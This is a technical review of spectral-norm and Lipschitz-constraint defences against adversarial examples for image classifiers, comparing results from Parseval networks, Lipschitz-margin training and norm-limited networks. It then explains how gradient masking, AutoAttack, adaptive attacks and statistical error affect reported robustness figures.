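Yoshida and Miyato tested their spectral norm penalty by measuring accuracy on ordinary test images, without attacking the networks. They used a VGG network on CIFAR-10, two architectures on CIFAR-100, and one on STL-10, which has only 5,000 training images. The penalty raised the VGG network's accuracy from 89.8% to 90.4% with training batches of 64 images, and from 85.8% to 88.5% with batches of 4,096. It gave the best accuracy of the four methods they compared in every large-batch test, but with small batches ordinary weight decay did slightly better on both CIFAR-100 networks. One of the four methods was a form of adversarial training, which they also tested only on ordinary images.

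The 2017 experiments are evidence about generalization only. Their closest measure of robustness was the length of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels, which, at the test images, tracked the gap between training and test accuracy. This length is poor evidence about the distance to the decision boundary, because the loss is almost flat wherever the network is confident. For example, if a two-class network's scores differ by 1 at a correctly classified image, multiplying both scores by 5 leaves the boundary where it was but shrinks the loss gradient at that image to about an eighth of its former length.

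### Parseval networks

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, set out to make networks robust and did attack them. Their penalty is the squared distance between WWᵀ and the identity matrix, which is zero when the rows of W are orthogonal and have length 1. They don't minimize it fully. After each ordinary training update, they take one small step:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

This step replaces each singular value σ by σ + β(σ − σ³), which lowers values above 1, raises values below 1 and leaves a value of 1 unchanged. With their CIFAR setting of β = 0.0003, a singular value of 2 becomes 1.9982. Training repeats the step tens of thousands of times, and in the fully connected networks they examined, the singular values clustered tightly around 1.

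They apply the step to the rearranged kernel of a convolution and then shrink the layer's output to allow for overlapping patches. For a 3 × 3 kernel the factor is 3, which corrects for the difference between the rearranged kernel's norm and the true norm. They also change the residual blocks so that each takes a weighted average of its input and output, with learned weights that sum to 1, instead of adding the two. A block whose layers satisfy the limit then has a Lipschitz bound of 1, whereas the bound for an ordinary block could reach 2.

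For the attack, they used the fast gradient sign method and reported its size as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

SNR = 20 log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂)

A higher ratio means a weaker attack. The perturbation's ℓ2 norm is 2.2% of the image's at a ratio of 33, 1% at 40 and 0.3% at 50. Since the attack changes every pixel value by ε, one can convert the ratio to an ℓ∞ budget. For an image whose pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, a ratio of 33 corresponds to an ε of about 2.9/255, and 50 to 0.4/255. The conversion is rough, partly because Cisse and colleagues normalized the CIFAR images before training. But the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 would give a ratio of about 24, a much stronger attack than any they tabulated.

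They tested wide residual networks, which have fewer layers than standard residual networks but more channels. The CIFAR networks had 28 layers and a width factor of 10, and the SVHN network had 16 layers and a width factor of 4. These are the accuracies, in per cent, without adversarial training:

| Network | Clean | SNR 50 | SNR 45 | SNR 40 | SNR 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.6 | 90.2 | 86.0 | 76.6 | 67.2 |
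| CIFAR-10, orthogonality only | 95.8 | 91.9 | 88.6 | 78.8 | 61.4 |
| CIFAR-10, full Parseval | 96.3 | 93.0 | 90.4 | 81.8 | 69.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 79.7 | 65.8 | 57.3 | 44.6 | 34.5 |
| CIFAR-100, orthogonality only | 81.1 | 70.3 | 63.8 | 50.0 | 33.0 |
| CIFAR-100, full Parseval | 80.7 | 72.4 | 66.4 | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| SVHN, ordinary | 98.4 | 97.0 | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.1 |
| SVHN, orthogonality only | 97.9 | 97.6 | 96.4 | 93.7 | 89.1 |
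| SVHN, full Parseval | 98.1 | 97.9 | 96.2 | 93.6 | 88.5 |

The full method helped most on CIFAR-100, where it gained 10.8 points at a ratio of 40. It gained between 1.9 and 5.1 points on CIFAR-10 and about one point or less on SVHN. CIFAR networks trained with orthogonality but without the averaging in residual blocks did worse than ordinary ones under the strongest attack, by 5.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. On all three datasets, the full method gained less at a ratio of 33 than at 40, although Cisse and colleagues describe the advantage of their networks as significant, "particularly in the high noise scenario".

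Training on perturbed images had a much larger effect. When Cisse and colleagues replaced half of each batch with one-step adversarial images, the ordinary network's accuracy at a ratio of 33 rose to 84.9% on CIFAR-10 and 51.8% on CIFAR-100. This comparison favours adversarial training, since the test used the same kind of attack as the training. Adding the Parseval constraints to adversarial training left accuracy almost unchanged on CIFAR-10, at 84.5%, and lowered it to 39.6% on CIFAR-100, although the constraints helped against the weaker attacks.

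The defence and the attack also use different norms. The constraints limit how much a layer stretches a perturbation in ℓ2, whereas the fast gradient sign method limits the perturbation's size in ℓ∞. Cisse and colleagues describe how to rescale the rows to limit the ℓ∞ norm instead, but did not try it.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still says that Parseval networks outperform ordinary ones against adversarial examples, but its entry does not specify the attack or its size.

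### The same constraints under a longer attack

Tsuzuku and colleagues tested both methods again in 2018. They trained the 16-layer SVHN architecture with weight decay, with the Parseval penalty, with Yoshida and Miyato's penalty, and with their own Lipschitz-margin training. They attacked each network with 100 iterations of the Carlini-Wagner attack, without random restarts, and counted the images that survived ℓ2 perturbations of three sizes on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. The accuracies are in per cent:

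| Training method | Clean | ℓ2 0.2 | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ2 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98.3 | 72.4 | 21.0 | 2.0 |
| Parseval | 98.3 | 71.4 | 17.9 | 0.9 |
| Spectral norm penalty | 98.3 | 73.7 | 20.4 | 1.4 |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.4 | 86.9 | 55.1 | 17.7 |

The Parseval network did slightly worse than the one with weight decay at every budget. The spectral norm penalty gained 1.3 points at the smallest budget and lost about half a point at each of the others. Differences this small could come from random initialization, so neither constraint appears to have had a useful effect.

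In the earlier SVHN test, Cisse and colleagues' Parseval network kept 88.5% accuracy at a ratio of 33, which is an ℓ2 length of about 0.62 for an image with a root mean square of 0.5. Tsuzuku and colleagues' version kept only 17.9% at a length of 0.5. The results differ partly because the hundred-step Carlini-Wagner attack finds adversarial images that the one-step fast gradient sign method misses. The fast gradient sign method also changes every pixel value equally, including those that hardly affect the scores, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack can concentrate on the values that affect them most.

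Tsuzuku and colleagues blame batch normalization for the failure of the two constraints. Both original papers used it without limiting its scale factors, and these factors can undo a limit on the weights. They also object that Parseval networks keep every singular value near 1, which prevents a layer from discarding features that the task does not need and that an attacker can exploit.

### What a margin term adds

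Lipschitz-margin training raised accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.5 from 21.0% to 55.1%, and lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points. The method adds a handicap to the scores of the wrong classes during training. To keep training stable, Tsuzuku and colleagues omit the handicap for misclassified images and apply only part of it to images where the correct class has a small lead. They also raise the target radius gradually over the first five passes through the data, to 0.01 for this network.

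The network had a proven robustness radius above 0.029 for more than half of the test images, where 0.029 is about a seventh of the smallest attack budget in the table. In a variant with a target radius of 0.1 and average pooling in place of some strided convolutions, the median proven radius rose above 0.08, and clean accuracy fell to 86%.

Tsuzuku and colleagues' comparison cannot show whether the margin term caused the gain in accuracy under attack. As they point out, Lipschitz-margin training also differs from the two failed methods by including the batch normalization layers in its Lipschitz bound, so training constrains those layers too. They did not train a network with only one of the two changes.

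Qian and Wegman (2018), in *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks*, give better evidence because they removed the parts of their method one at a time. They build a network in which no layer can lengthen a perturbation in ℓ2 by dividing each weight matrix by an upper bound on its spectral norm. The bound is the square root of the largest absolute row sum of WᵀW or of WWᵀ, whichever is smaller. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), the bound is √6, or 2.45, and the true norm is 2.29. Power iteration can underestimate the norm and so leave the layer's norm larger than intended, but dividing by this bound can only make it smaller than intended. Unlike the Parseval penalty, dividing by the bound also leaves a layer free to have small singular values.

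Qian and Wegman make two changes to the architecture that help the network keep images of different classes apart. An ordinary ReLU unit outputs zero for every negative input, which erases the difference between two images that produce different negative values, so they use units that output both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). They also replace max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each window, with the Euclidean length of all the values in the window.

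Their margin term rewards large gaps directly. Let p be the softmax probability of the correct class after multiplying all the scores by a constant z. The term is

(1/z) · average of ln(1 − p)

For two classes this equals the average of −(1/z) ln(1 + e^(z·gap)), which approaches minus the gap as the gap grows. At a gap of 5, with z = 1, widening the gap slightly lowers the margin term by 99% of the increase, but lowers the usual cross-entropy by only 0.7% of it. Cross-entropy therefore has little further effect on images that the network already classifies confidently, while the margin term keeps pushing them away from the boundary. The proportions are reversed for an image that the network gets badly wrong, so a strong margin term favours widening the gap on easy images over correcting the hard ones.

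The margin term is useless without the norm limit, since training could satisfy it by multiplying all the scores by a large number. Qian and Wegman's tests on MNIST confirm this. They used 1,000 iterations of the Carlini-Wagner attack and an ℓ2 budget of 3:

| MNIST network | Clean accuracy | Average gap | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.7% | 2.8 | 20.3% |
| Without the weight limit | 99.4% | 68.3 | 0% |
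| Without the margin term | 99.2% | 2.2 | 8.9% |
| With ordinary max pooling | 98.8% | 1.3 | 9.9% |
| With ordinary ReLU units | 98.0% | 2.5 | 15.1% |

Removing the margin term eliminated 11.4 of the 20.3 points gained in this experiment, or more than half, and restoring max pooling eliminated almost as many. The losses from these two changes and from removing the two-sided units add up to 27 points, more than the full method gained, so the parts evidently depend on one another. The average gap doesn't explain the results by itself, since the network without the margin term had a wider average gap than the one with max pooling but did slightly worse under attack. Strengthening the margin term beyond the setting in the table raised attacked accuracy to 24.7% but lowered clean accuracy to 97.9%.

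### How many steps the attack takes

Qian and Wegman also varied the number of attack iterations. On MNIST, with the same budget of 3, an ordinary network with no defence kept 70.2% accuracy after 100 iterations, 0.05% after 1,000 and none after 10,000. Their own network kept 77.6%, 20.3% and 20.1% at the same points, and stayed at 20.1% up to a million iterations. A test with 100 iterations would have been misleading, because the undefended network would have appeared fairly robust and the norm limit and margin term would have appeared to add about seven points.

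On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, 100 iterations were enough to reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to 0%, so the number of steps an attack needs varies with the dataset and network. On SVHN, Tsuzuku and colleagues' 100 iterations broke the weight-decay network almost completely at a budget of 1.0, but more steps might have lowered the 55.1% accuracy that Lipschitz-margin training kept at 0.5.

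Qian and Wegman's CIFAR-10 network had 79.2% accuracy on clean images, compared with 95.0% for the ordinary network, and kept 10.1% under attack at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5. A classifier that gave every image the same label would score 10%. The budget is three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so the low figure does not rule out a useful defence at smaller budgets. Adding adversarial training raised the ℓ2 figures to 24.4% on MNIST and 20.4% on CIFAR-10. They also tried 1,000-iteration attacks in ℓ∞, where the CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training kept 32.3% at 8/256 and the MNIST network kept 7.0% at 0.3.

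They attribute the steady accuracy under longer attacks to the norm-limited network's guarantee. In their design, which treats each class score as a separate network, the guaranteed radius is half the gap. The average gap on MNIST is 2.8, which guarantees a radius of 1.4, less than half the budget of 3. On CIFAR-10 the average gap is 0.34, so the typical guarantee is about 0.17, against a budget of 1.5. The guarantee therefore does not cover a typical image at these budgets. Accuracy more likely held steady because the attack had stopped finding new adversarial images, which suggests that the attack was long enough but does not prove that no others exist.

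### Leaving the last layer out of the penalty

Later work applied the penalty to networks that learn general-purpose features. After pretraining such a network, practitioners replace its last layer with a new one trained for each task, so any penalty on the original last layer is wasted. In *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024) therefore penalize the squared spectral norm of every layer except the last.

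Exempting the last layer from the penalty can matter even when one network is trained from start to finish. In a toy problem with four points in a plane, Yang and colleagues found that penalizing all layers mostly shrank the last one, which makes the scores smaller but hardly moves the boundary. With the last layer exempt, the boundary moved further from the points. This result isn't guaranteed in theory, because in a ReLU network one can divide the hidden weights by 10, adjust the biases, and multiply the last layer by 10, which greatly reduces the penalty but leaves the classifier unchanged. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a later layer can undo a uniform rescaling of the features.

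Yang and colleagues judged robustness with the Tangent Attack. It starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original, searching for the closest point with a different label. The attack uses only the network's predicted labels, not its gradients, so gradient masking alone cannot defeat it. But the search is heuristic, so the distance it finds may be larger than the true distance to the boundary. Yang and colleagues note that black-box tests make it hard to evaluate a defence conclusively.

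They report the average length of the successful perturbations, not accuracy at a fixed budget:

- On MNIST, with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, both penalties lengthened the average perturbation over 1,000 test images and slightly reduced accuracy. Exempting the last layer gave the larger gain in distance and the smaller loss of accuracy.
- On CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer residual network, both penalties improved distance and accuracy by similar amounts. Most of the gain came from images that had been very close to the boundary.
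- With Barlow Twins, a method that learns features without labels, the gain in average distance on CIFAR-10 was small.
- The gains were substantial when they pretrained a 50-layer network on ImageNet with the penalty and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 without one. All the fine-tuned networks reached about 96% accuracy. Applying a penalty during fine-tuning usually reduced the distance.

These averages come from ten training runs each, a safeguard that many of the earlier comparisons lack. However, an average distance can rise without changing accuracy at the budget of interest, for instance if the distance grows only for images that were already farther from the boundary than that budget. The CIFAR-10 result is more encouraging because the images nearest the boundary gained the most distance.

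### Two perceptrons with very different bounds

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about language models, but it includes a small test of adversarial attacks on two fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10. Both networks classified about 45% of ordinary images correctly, but one had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. Over 2,000 test images, the network with the smaller bound lost accuracy more gradually as the ℓ2 perturbation grew, and it was more accurate at the larger perturbation sizes.

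The bounds use the root mean square of a vector's entries instead of its Euclidean length. For 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, converting to the ordinary ℓ2 constant multiplies a bound by √(10/3,072), which gives about 0.87 for the first network and 435 for the second. By the radius formula, guaranteeing an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 would take gaps of 0.61 and 307, respectively. Only the first is plausible for a trained classifier, so the small bound could support a meaningful proof. The first network's gaps may also be smaller, so the difference in bounds doesn't mean it is 500 times as robust.

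Newhouse and colleagues also report that the constrained network's average probability for the correct class started lower and declined more slowly. Smaller scores would produce that pattern even if the decision boundary had not moved, so the accuracy curves are more useful evidence.

Matching the clean accuracies makes the comparison fairer than most, but the networks differ in more than their bounds. The constrained network was trained with a new optimizer, Muon, whose weight updates have a fixed spectral norm, and a procedure that approximately clips large singular values. The other was trained with the more common AdamW and weight decay. One pair of networks is not enough to tell how much of the difference comes from the norm limit. The clean accuracy of 45% is also less than half of what wide residual networks reach on the same images, so the result may not carry over to competitive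 classifiers.

### The results together

The table gives accuracies in per cent, first without norm control and then with it. It shows accuracy under the strongest tabulated attack for the Parseval networks and at the middle attack budget for the SVHN comparison.

| Study and method | Data and network | Attack | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshida and Miyato, spectral penalty | CIFAR-10, VGG, batches of 64 | None | 89.8 → 90.4 | Not measured |
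| Cisse and colleagues, full Parseval | CIFAR-10, wide residual | FGSM, SNR 33 | 95.6 → 96.3 | 67.2 → 69.1 |
| Same | CIFAR-100, wide residual | FGSM, SNR 33 | 79.7 → 80.7 | 34.5 → 41.2 |
| Same | SVHN, wide residual | FGSM, SNR 33 | 98.4 → 98.1 | 88.1 → 88.5 |
| Tsuzuku and colleagues, Parseval | SVHN, wide residual | Carlini-Wagner, 100 iterations, ℓ2 0.5 | 98.3 → 98.3 | 21.0 → 17.9 |
| Same, spectral penalty | Same | Same | 98.3 → 98.3 | 21.0 → 20.4 |
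| Same, Lipschitz-margin training | Same | Same | 98.3 → 96.4 | 21.0 → 55.1 |
| Qian and Wegman, norm limit and margin | MNIST, nonexpansive network | Carlini-Wagner, 10,000 iterations, ℓ2 3 | 99.1 → 98.7 | 0 → 20.1 |
| Same | CIFAR-10, nonexpansive network | Carlini-Wagner, 10,000 iterations, ℓ2 1.5 | 95.0 → 79.2 | 0 → 10.1 |
| Yang and colleagues, last layer exempt | CIFAR-10, 18-layer residual | Tangent Attack, smallest ℓ2 change found | Improved | Average distance rose |
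| Newhouse and colleagues, clipped singular values | CIFAR-10, perceptron | ℓ2 perturbations of increasing size | About 45 → about 45 | Higher at larger budgets |

A gain in the last column shows that a network resisted that row's attack better than its comparison network did. It does not establish either network's robust accuracy, because accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on it. It also does not establish which network is more robust, because a stronger attack may lower one network's accuracy much more than the other's. Qian and Wegman saw such a reversal on MNIST when they compared their network with an adversarially trained one from Madry's group. After 100 attack iterations, the adversarially trained network had 91.7% accuracy and theirs had 77.6%. After 10,000 iterations, the adversarially trained network had 16.0% and theirs had 20.1%.

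## How stronger attacks changed the reported figures

An image counts as correctly classified only if every attack on it fails, so adding a stronger attack to a test can lower accuracy under attack but cannot raise it. The early tests of norm control mostly used attacks with a single gradient step or about a hundred iterations, so stronger attacks could reduce the reported accuracy substantially.

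Three groups re-tested published defences between 2018 and 2020 and found that stronger attacks lowered many of the reported robustness figures. None of the defences they tested used operator norm regularization, so the results are not direct evidence of whether it works. But they show how often published figures were wrong when most norm-control methods were new, and why.

### Gradient masking

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018. All nine were said to resist an attacker who knows the network's weights, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, meaning that their gradients did not lead an attack towards adversarial images even though such images existed. The paper's attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

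One cause of masking is an operation whose output changes in jumps. A defence called thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues used the true encoding to compute the network's output and a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, accuracy fell from 50% to 0%. With adversarial training added, it fell from 80% to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved by itself.

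Randomness can also mask gradients, because a gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. Averaging the gradient over many draws solves this. The third cause is a very long chain of computations, which makes gradients shrink to nothing or grow without limit.

The two defences without masking both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the reported accuracy of either. Most norm-regularized networks are deterministic and use ordinary layers, so they lack the jumps and randomness that caused most of the other seven defences to fail. But the scale of their scores can still make a gradient attack unreliable.

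### Two larger rounds of re-testing

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack and ran it with the same settings on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. For 48 of them, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported. The median fall was 3.9 percentage points, but 13 networks lost more than 10 points and eight lost more than 30. The remaining network scored 0.03 points higher than reported, and its designers had already tested it with 180 restarts of PGD.

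The two methods in the sample most similar to norm control were a penalty on curvature and Jacobian adversarial regularization, though neither limits an operator norm. The two networks trained with the curvature penalty lost fewer than three percentage points each, while the Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Network fell from 15.5% to 0.26%.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose 13 defences from three leading conferences, designed an attack for each, and got past them all. Nearly all the original papers had included an adaptive attack, but often it had been adapted to an earlier defence, or it maximized a loss that could rise without bringing the image closer to a wrong label.

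The table lists some of the drops from the three studies. All are for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks. The perturbation budget was 0.01 for the ensemble trained for diversity and 8/255 or 0.031 for the rest.

| Re-test | Defence | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Same | PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
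| Croce and Hein | Madry and colleagues' adversarial training | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| Same | Curvature penalty, larger network | 41.4% | 38.5% |
| Same | Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.6% |
| Tramèr and colleagues | k-winners-take-all activation, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Same | Ensemble trained for diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
| Same | Mixing the input with other images | About 57% | 43.9% |

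Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that illustrated different ideas, and Croce and Hein relied on authors who released or shared their models. Neither sample was random, so the share of defences that failed does not estimate the chance that a norm-regularized network would fail. But a figure reported by a defence's own designers was clearly weak evidence at the time, even when they had tested the defence using PGD with many steps.

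### AutoAttack's four parts

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as correct only if all four fail. Its settings are the same for every network, so testers cannot weaken it by choosing a poor step size.

Auto-PGD (APGD) is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed points in a run of 100 iterations. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the cross-entropy loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far. This exposes networks that seemed robust only because the original tests used steps that were too large or too small. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size soon stops making progress, so running many iterations is not enough to make a test strong.

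APGD on a margin ratio runs the same search as APGD on cross-entropy but with a different loss, once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. It works on networks whose scores are on a scale that makes cross-entropy uninformative. It was the most reliable of the four attacks. On every network it was within 12 points of the best attack, while APGD on cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind.

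The Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack approximates the decision boundary as linear to find the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. It uses gradients of the scores rather than of a loss, and it works on some networks with masked gradients.

Square Attack randomly changes square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to misclassifying it. It needs only the network's scores, so it can work even when the gradients are useless to an attacker. One network tested used k-winners-take-all activations, which set all but the largest values in a layer to zero and so make the output jump. FAB, which relies on gradients, found no adversarial images for this network and left its accuracy at 79.3%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%.

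The combined attacks are often stronger than the best single attack because they succeed on different images. One network trained with bilateral adversarial training had accuracies of 59.1%, 33.6%, 31.2% and 64.2% under the four attacks separately, but 29.4% under all four together.

### Why the scale of the scores matters

Multiplying all of a network's scores by a positive constant doesn't change its decisions, but it can change the result of an attack on the cross-entropy loss. The gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels is a weighted sum of the gradients of the class scores. The weight of the correct class is −(1 − p), where p is its softmax probability, and the weight of each wrong class is its own softmax probability.

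When the scores are large, these weights become zero. With two classes and single-precision arithmetic, p rounds to exactly 1 once the gap between the scores exceeds about 17. Beyond a gap of about 100, the other probability also rounds to 0, and no gradient is left. PGD in ℓ∞ uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one, but a gradient of zero gives no direction.

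Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% clean accuracy. Almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective until they divided the network's scores by a constant. In the main test, APGD on cross-entropy left accuracy at 79.7%, while APGD on the margin ratio reduced it to 41.2%.

Small scores cause a different problem by drawing the attack away from the class it is most likely to reach. Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class a score of 5, the runner-up 4 and the other eight classes 0. The runner-up has 87% of the total weight on the wrong classes, so the attack concentrates on it. Dividing every score by 10 leaves the decision boundary unchanged but reduces the runner-up's share to 16%, so the attack works mostly to raise the scores of the eight classes that are far behind.

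The margin ratio avoids both problems. Croce and Hein call it the difference of logits ratio, or DLR (logits are the scores before the softmax step):

DLR loss = −(correct class's score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For scores of 5, 4 and 0, the loss is −1/5, or −0.2. Dividing the scores by 10 gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0, and the loss is still −0.2 because the factor cancels between the numerator and the denominator. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss either, since the formula contains only differences. The loss becomes positive exactly when another class scores higher than the correct one. AutoAttack's targeted version uses the chosen wrong class in the numerator and the average of the third- and fourth-highest scores in the denominator, so it is also independent of scale.

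Norm regularization often compresses the scores, as the rescaling argument predicts, and many norm-limited networks are also trained with a temperature. If a tester attacks such a network without the temperature, the scores may be so close together that cross-entropy spreads the gradient over all the classes. With a temperature of 100, a gap of 0.5 becomes 50, and rounding can spoil the gradient. An ordinary network may have scores on a different scale again. A difference in accuracy under cross-entropy PGD could then reflect how well the attack suits each network, even if the two are equally robust.

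Two other kinds of attack depend on the scale of the scores. Standard PGD fixes the length of each step, but some implementations move in proportion to the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues found this error in the code for one defence, where the cross-entropy attack succeeded 8.5% of the time and a margin attack over 32%. Dividing the scores by 100 would shrink each step of such a margin attack by the same factor, so a norm penalty could make the attack fail just by making the scores smaller. The Carlini-Wagner attack balances the size of the perturbation against a term that depends on the scores. If the scores shrink by a factor of 100, the weight on that term has to grow by the same factor to keep the balance, and a search over too narrow a range of weights will not reach it.

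### Testing a norm-regularized network

An adaptive test starts from a guess about why a standard attack might fail. For a norm-regularized network the obvious suspect is the scale of the scores, so the tester should compare cross-entropy at several scales with the plain score gap and the margin ratio, and target each wrong class in turn. Step size, number of steps, restarts and starting points also need to vary. Tramèr and colleagues show how much these settings can matter in their attack on the diversity-trained ensemble. Its designers had used PGD with ten steps:

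| Attack on the ensemble | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, repeated three times per image | 7% |
| With an added attack that starts from a misclassified image | 5% |
| Added attack repeated several times | 0% |

Adding an attack with a different starting point helped, but going beyond 250 steps did not. The added attack, Brendel & Bethge, starts from an image far from the original that the network already misclassifies, then moves along the decision boundary towards the original. PGD starts close to the original and moves outwards, so it can get stuck at points that Brendel & Bethge never reaches.

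The test also needs at least one attack that does not use gradients, and that attack must be allowed enough queries. When Croce and Hein doubled Square Attack's limit to 10,000 queries and ran it from ten random starts, the k-winners-take-all network's accuracy fell from 20.4% to 8.0%, although they measured the 8.0% on only 500 images.

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients:

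- A one-step attack beats an iterative one.
- An attack without access to gradients beats one that has it.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial images that a gradient attack missed.
- Increasing the budget does not make the attack more successful.
- Accuracy stays above zero when the budget is unlimited.

The last sign can appear at a finite budget. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A network gives that grey image one label, so it can correctly classify at most one class, or 10% of the CIFAR-10 test images. The same limit applies at an ℓ2 budget of 27.7, which is enough to turn any CIFAR-10 image grey. The designers of a defence based on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, so their attack must have failed. Tramèr and colleagues traced the failure to numerically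 unstable operations and reduced accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from 57% to under 5%.

If a norm-limited network comes with a robustness proof, researchers can also compare its accuracy under attack with its certified accuracy. If accuracy under attack is lower at the same perturbation budget, the proof, the attack or the pixel scale is wrong.

In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that a defence can pass all these checks and still mask gradients. They object that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test. Athalye and colleagues had already warned that the list might be incomplete.

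### Chance differences and tuning

Even a perfect attack would give a slightly different accuracy on a different sample of test images. For a true accuracy p and n images, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points for 2,000 images and 0.5 points for 10,000. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the interval for 2,000 images is 50% plus or minus 2.2 points.

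The error in the difference between two networks' accuracies is usually smaller when both are tested on the same images, because only images that exactly one network classifies correctly affect the difference. If two networks with similar accuracy differ in this way on 10% of 2,000 images, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points, compared with 1.6 for separate samples. Few papers report this percentage, so readers usually can't calculate the smaller error.

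Accuracy varies between training runs because each starts from different random weights, and testing on more images does not remove this variation. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports standard deviations of about 0.3 points over three runs for two fast forms of adversarial training, under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), the two best methods at 8/255 reach 42.43% ± 0.58 and 41.65% ± 0.45 over three runs. A one-point gain from a norm penalty is therefore hard to tell from chance when only one network was trained with the penalty and one without.

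Tuning adds a bias in the defence's favour. Suppose a researcher tries ten equally good penalty strengths, and each measured accuracy has an independent error of 1.1 points. The best of the ten will look about 1.7 points better than it is. In practice the bias is smaller, because all ten networks are tested on the same images and so share some of their error. Choosing the strength on separate images and then training again from new random weights removes the bias.

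A defence can also overfit to the attack used to develop it. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports that networks trained on FGSM images with a budget of 8/255 classify 84.9% of clean images correctly, but no images under AutoAttack at that budget. The effect was less extreme for networks trained with the paper's own method, which kept 51.3% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and 42.4% under AutoAttack. Even a fairly long PGD test can therefore overstate robust accuracy by about nine percentage points.

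### The level to beat

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. These are some of its figures for CIFAR-10 on April 2, 2026, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Network | Data beyond the CIFAR-10 training set | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
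| Best with 50 million synthetic images | 50 million synthetic images | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Best without additional data | None | 86.10% | 58.09% |
| Madry and colleagues' adversarial training | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Ordinary training | None | 94.78% | 0.0% |

The best entry, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), uses 6,000 synthetic images for every CIFAR-10 training image. A norm-regularized network trained on only the original 50,000 images should instead be compared with the best entry without additional data, which scores 58.09%. That entry is a wide residual network with 34 layers, so the comparison is fair only for networks of similar size.

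The 2020 AutoAttack results in Croce and Hein for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are useful as history but too old to serve as a standard, because the best CIFAR-10 figure has since risen from 59.5% to 73.7%. They tested two CIFAR-100 networks at 8/255. The better one, which used pretraining, had 28.4% accuracy under attack, and the other had about 19%. Their ImageNet network had 27.6% at 4/255, measured on 1,000 images, which implies a standard error of 1.4 points.

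### Where AutoAttack falls short

AutoAttack remains the usual test, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still calls it the standard tool. But Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic attack can replace one designed for the particular defence.

The corrections on RobustBench support both positions. For several adversarially trained networks of ordinary design, the leaderboard also lists the result of adding a further attack that targets many classes. It lowered AutoAttack's figure by at most 0.13 points. The large corrections are for networks with unusual components:

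| Unusual component | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in features | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on another network | 72.08% | 68.94% |
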